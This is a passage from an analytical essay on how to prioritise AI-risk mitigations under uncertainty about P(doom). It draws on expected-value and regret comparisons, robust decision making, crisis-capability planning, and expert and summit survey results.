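The figure for treaty work is also the least reliable, because it assumes that the treaty causes the whole gap between the two conditional risks (20% and 4%). If half of that gap exists only because governments sign treaties in worlds that were already safer, treaty work reduces risk by 0.16 percentage points. If governments sign mainly when AI has frightened them, the reduction could be more than 0.32 points.

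### When the total matters

Suppose a more optimistic person halves every conditional risk, lowering P(doom) to 8.2%. If each measure still removes the same fraction of the risk it targets, all four results halve and their order stays the same. Two people can therefore disagree about P(doom) by a factor of two, or even a hundred, and still agree on how to spend a fixed budget.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, one sceptic said that policy should be the same whether the risk of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, and that both risks were far too high. Another sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

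This holds only for measures that do little harm. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but delay new medicines, and 20 million people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive, someone who puts the risk at 25% expects the policy to save 200 million lives, so they should support it. Someone who puts it at 1% expects it to save 8 million, so they should oppose it. The policy is worth the delay only for someone whose estimate is above 2.5%. If only one million people would die because of the delay, both should support the policy.

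The threshold for funding a mitigation is lower if future generations count too, since extinction would prevent them from existing. It also depends on what else the money could do, because a person choosing between AI and pandemics needs to know roughly how large each risk is.

A P(doom) range needs narrowing if it includes the threshold for supporting a policy, which is 2.5% for the costly policy. Someone whose range is 0.2% to 3% should therefore try to narrow it before taking a position, while someone whose range is 5% to 40% can already support the policy because the whole range is above the threshold.

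### Rules with and without probabilities

The comparison of the four measures used expected value, multiplying each effect by its probability and adding up the results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same idea to when advanced AI will arrive. It separates a scenario's probability from its "leverage", a given strategy's expected impact if that scenario happens. For war safeguards, war is an unlikely scenario with high leverage. The method's weakness is that someone who can't tell whether war is 8% or 15% likely also can't tell which measure is best.

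Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where the future is hard to predict. Analysts start with several strategies and use a computer model to test each one in many possible futures. They then look for the conditions that make a strategy fail and try to improve it. Robert Lempert, who led much of this work, argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems such as climate change.

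*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example in which Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two in 1,611 possible futures. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it. The analysts also mapped how likely conditions such as high climate damage would have to be for each policy to do best. The 11% threshold for war safeguards is a small version of such a map. People can use it to see what they would have to believe to prefer one measure, even if they disagree about what is true.

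A common way to compare strategies in this kind of analysis is by regret, the difference between a strategy's result in some future and the best result that any available strategy would have had there. This table shows how many percentage points of risk each of the four measures removes if the world is heading for a given scenario:

| Measure | A. Open race | B. Great-power conflict | C. Partial coordination | D. Verified limits | E. Remainder | Largest regret |
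|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 4.8 (in B) |
| War safeguards | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 (in A) |
| Race safeguards | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 (in B) |
| Treaty work | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 (in B) |

The 0.64 for treaty work comes from turning 4% of open races (two points out of 50) into verified limits, where the risk is 16 points lower. Treaty work does worse than race safeguards in an open race and no better in any other scenario, so on these figures it is a poor choice whatever probabilities one assigns to the scenarios.

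Someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret should choose war safeguards. Someone who wants to be close to the best result in as many scenarios as possible should choose safety research, which comes within 0.2 points of the best in four out of five scenarios. Doing without probabilities therefore doesn't remove the disagreement, because people then have to agree on what "robust" means.

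Mogensen and Thorstad raise two further problems. The first is that a measure of robustness looks suspiciously like a probability. Counting "four scenarios out of five" gives verified limits the same weight as the open race, as if the two were equally likely. They suggest that this worry may have an answer. The second problem is why anyone should settle for a strategy that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the best one. In reply, they compare the choice to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each possible future is like a voter who approves every strategy that does well enough there.

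The comparison also shows that the method is vulnerable to how the person divides up the scenarios. If they split great-power conflict into six kinds of war, war safeguards would do best in six of the ten scenarios, even though nothing about the world had changed.

### Preparing for a crisis without ranking its causes

Mengesha and colleagues, who plan for AI crises with a library of unweighted scenarios, accept this point. They write that leaving out weights isn't neutral, since the mix of scenarios in the library then weights the threats implicitly. They still prefer an unweighted library to ranking threats by likelihood. They note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

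Instead of asking which crisis is most likely, they ask what a government would have to be able to do in each one. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. The researchers rated whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether anything could replace it and how much harm using it might cause. They then compared five ways of setting priorities:

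- choose what helps in the most scenarios without serious side effects
- count only the cases where a capability changes the outcome of the crisis
- allow only capabilities that put no third party's safety at risk
- choose what nothing else can replace
- choose what nothing else can replace in the existential scenarios.

Most of these rules ranked the mitigations in nearly the same order, with coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive effects, which put containing deployed AI systems first. Containment had a decisive effect in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for coordinating institutions.

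If this result held up, governments could start preparing before they agreed on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. But the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. Some of their advice is easy enough to follow anyway, such as deciding in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis.

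Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as government expertise in testing AI systems, from policies that make sense only on one view of the timing. For example, a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that there is time to wait. They recommend making the investments now and setting explicit conditions for reviewing the policies.

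However, a preference for measures that help in every scenario can lead people to neglect measures that are indispensable in only one. For example, a method for checking compliance with an AI treaty is useless in most scenarios, but if nobody develops it beforehand, a government that suddenly wants a treaty may not be able to get one.

### Working where success is possible

Very pessimistic people sometimes argue that if catastrophe is almost certain in the most likely scenario, it is better to work on less likely ones where effort could still make a difference. Card players call this "playing to your outs", which means that a losing player should assume the cards that could save them are still to come.

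Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is so hard to control that catastrophe is 99% likely, and a 10% chance that the risk is only 50%. Their P(doom) is 94.1%. A project that lowers the odds of catastrophe by a tenth in either case would reduce 99% to 98.9% and 50% to 47.4%. Weighted by the probability of each case, these reductions are worth 0.10 percentage points in the hard case and 0.26 in the easier one. More than two-thirds of the project's value comes from the case the person considers unlikely.

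*AI Options, not 'Optimism'* makes the related argument that if avoiding disaster takes several unprecedented successes, any scenario in which things go well will look unrealistic, so planners will give it little attention. They may then neglect the futures their plans are supposed to bring about.

This approach is risky because each convenient assumption is easy to justify by itself. Someone who plans for a world in which AI is fairly easy to control, the leading companies cooperate and the US and China sign a treaty may be planning for very few worlds. If each assumption is 30% likely given the ones before it, all three hold only 2.7% of the time. The plan's advantage in those worlds would have to be enormous to make up for how unlikely they are. The reasoning also applies mainly to people with very high risk estimates. In the example, the conditional risks range from 4% to 30%, so no scenario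 is close to hopeless.

### Hedging against neglected cases

The value of extra work on a scenario also depends on how much effort it already gets, because the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. A rough rule estimates this value by dividing the scenario's share of the risk by its share of existing effort. If a community spends 90% of its effort on the open race and 2% on great-power conflict, the rule gives 61 / 90 = 0.7 for the race and 18 / 2 = 9 for war, so the next person to join would do about 13 times as much good by working on war.

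That advice becomes less useful as more people follow it. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, argues that taking this uncertainty seriously matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for one person's plans. A community can cover several scenarios while each member concentrates on the one that suits their skills.

Mitigations in a portfolio can work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues point out that preventing AI accidents may also prevent a shock that would lead to a ban on dangerous AI. If Bates is right that most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds, some effort should go into finding out whether ours is one of them.

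### When tiny probabilities take over

Expected value calculations have a well-known problem: a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain, smaller one. Suppose one project is certain to save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If preventing extinction would allow a quadrillion future people to live, the second project saves 100,000 lives in expectation and seems a hundred times better. Anyone who can invent a large enough disaster could use this reasoning to claim almost any amount of money. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about AI policy, arguing that appeals to catastrophic tail risks could "justify almost any level of precautionary spending". The harms of too much precaution, such as research that nobody pursues, are harder to see.

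One reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks assessed as less likely than once in 100,000 years. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction, 0.38% by 2100, is among the lowest estimates from any group of forecasters. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, it is about once in 20,000 years, or five times as likely as the British cutoff.

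People can reasonably judge a project as a whole and then ask whether they are useful members of it. A critic can object that what matters is each person's chance of making a difference. If the safety research in the example takes 10,000 people, each one's average share of the 0.66 points is about one in 1.5 million. But individual shares are also small in many other things that people sensibly do together. Elections are important even though a single voter rarely decides one.

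Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some limit, as the British assessment does. This rules out the one-in-ten-billion project, but the result depends on how people divide up the risks. Four kinds of disaster, each expected once in 200,000 years, would all fall below the limit, although together they amount to one disaster every 50,000 years. A person could instead put a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth, but near the ceiling, saving another billion lives would add almost no value.

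The most practical reply is that nobody can tell a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction from a one-in-ten-trillion chance, or from an equal chance of causing it by accident. The public's answers about extinction can differ by a factor of 750,000 between two methods of asking, so a calculation that depends on the tenth decimal place deserves no weight. The four measures in the example also have uncertain effects, but someone can describe how each would work, look for evidence that it does and notice if it backfires. A person whose P(doom) is 1% or more can justify working on AI risk without counting a quadrillion future people, and anyone who can justify it only by counting them should be suspicious of that argument.

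### What 272 experts considered most urgent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent attempt to set priorities among AI risks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, comparing a world with no new mitigations to one with pragmatic ones. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

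For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The table shows the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the 24 risks. Catastrophic harm can be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

| Risk | No new mitigations | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
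| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Racing is the smallest of these risks, but mitigation helps with it the most, or nearly the most, lowering its probability by about ten points, or more than half. That seems to support work on cooperation.

But Saeri and colleagues warn that they can't tell why some risks fell further than others. The experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce or assumed that work on them was already under way. A higher starting figure also leaves more room to fall, though that doesn't explain the result for racing, which started lower than the others. However, different experts rated different risks, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts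 by organisations and governments, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. They didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The results therefore give a rough idea of how much risk the experts thought could be removed, but not of how much a given effort would remove.

When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27% chose the same risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. The experts agreed more about who should act, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with forecasting records, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Some had nominated themselves, which may have made the group more worried than AI experts in general.

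### What the Summit's attendees wanted more of

Before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees whether people who deal with existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to each area of work than they do now. This is closer to the question a donor faces. Of the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, 43 (73%) wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. The average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals was −0.14.

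They may still have considered misaligned AI a greater danger than human takeover. A person can think that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk and still want the next million dollars to go elsewhere, if that problem already has most of the researchers. Preferences also varied with when people expected AI able to do most jobs. Those who thought it would probably exist by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

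Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Like the Delphi panel, respondents looked mainly to governments and companies for the next reductions in risk.

The critic who objected to how the organisers chose their guests also objected to these results. The organisers' reading list included memos in which prominent members of the community urged more work on human takeover, and the survey then found that attendees agreed. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos appeared first. Another commenter listed five groups whose views differ from those of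 the event's main circle, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee estimated that about half of these groups were decently represented.

The critic also suspected that people interpreted the question differently. Some may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one area meant less for another, while others may have voted for more of everything. Either way, the answers depend on how the community was spending its resources in early 2026. If money and researchers move into work on human takeover, the share of people who want still more of it should fall, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.
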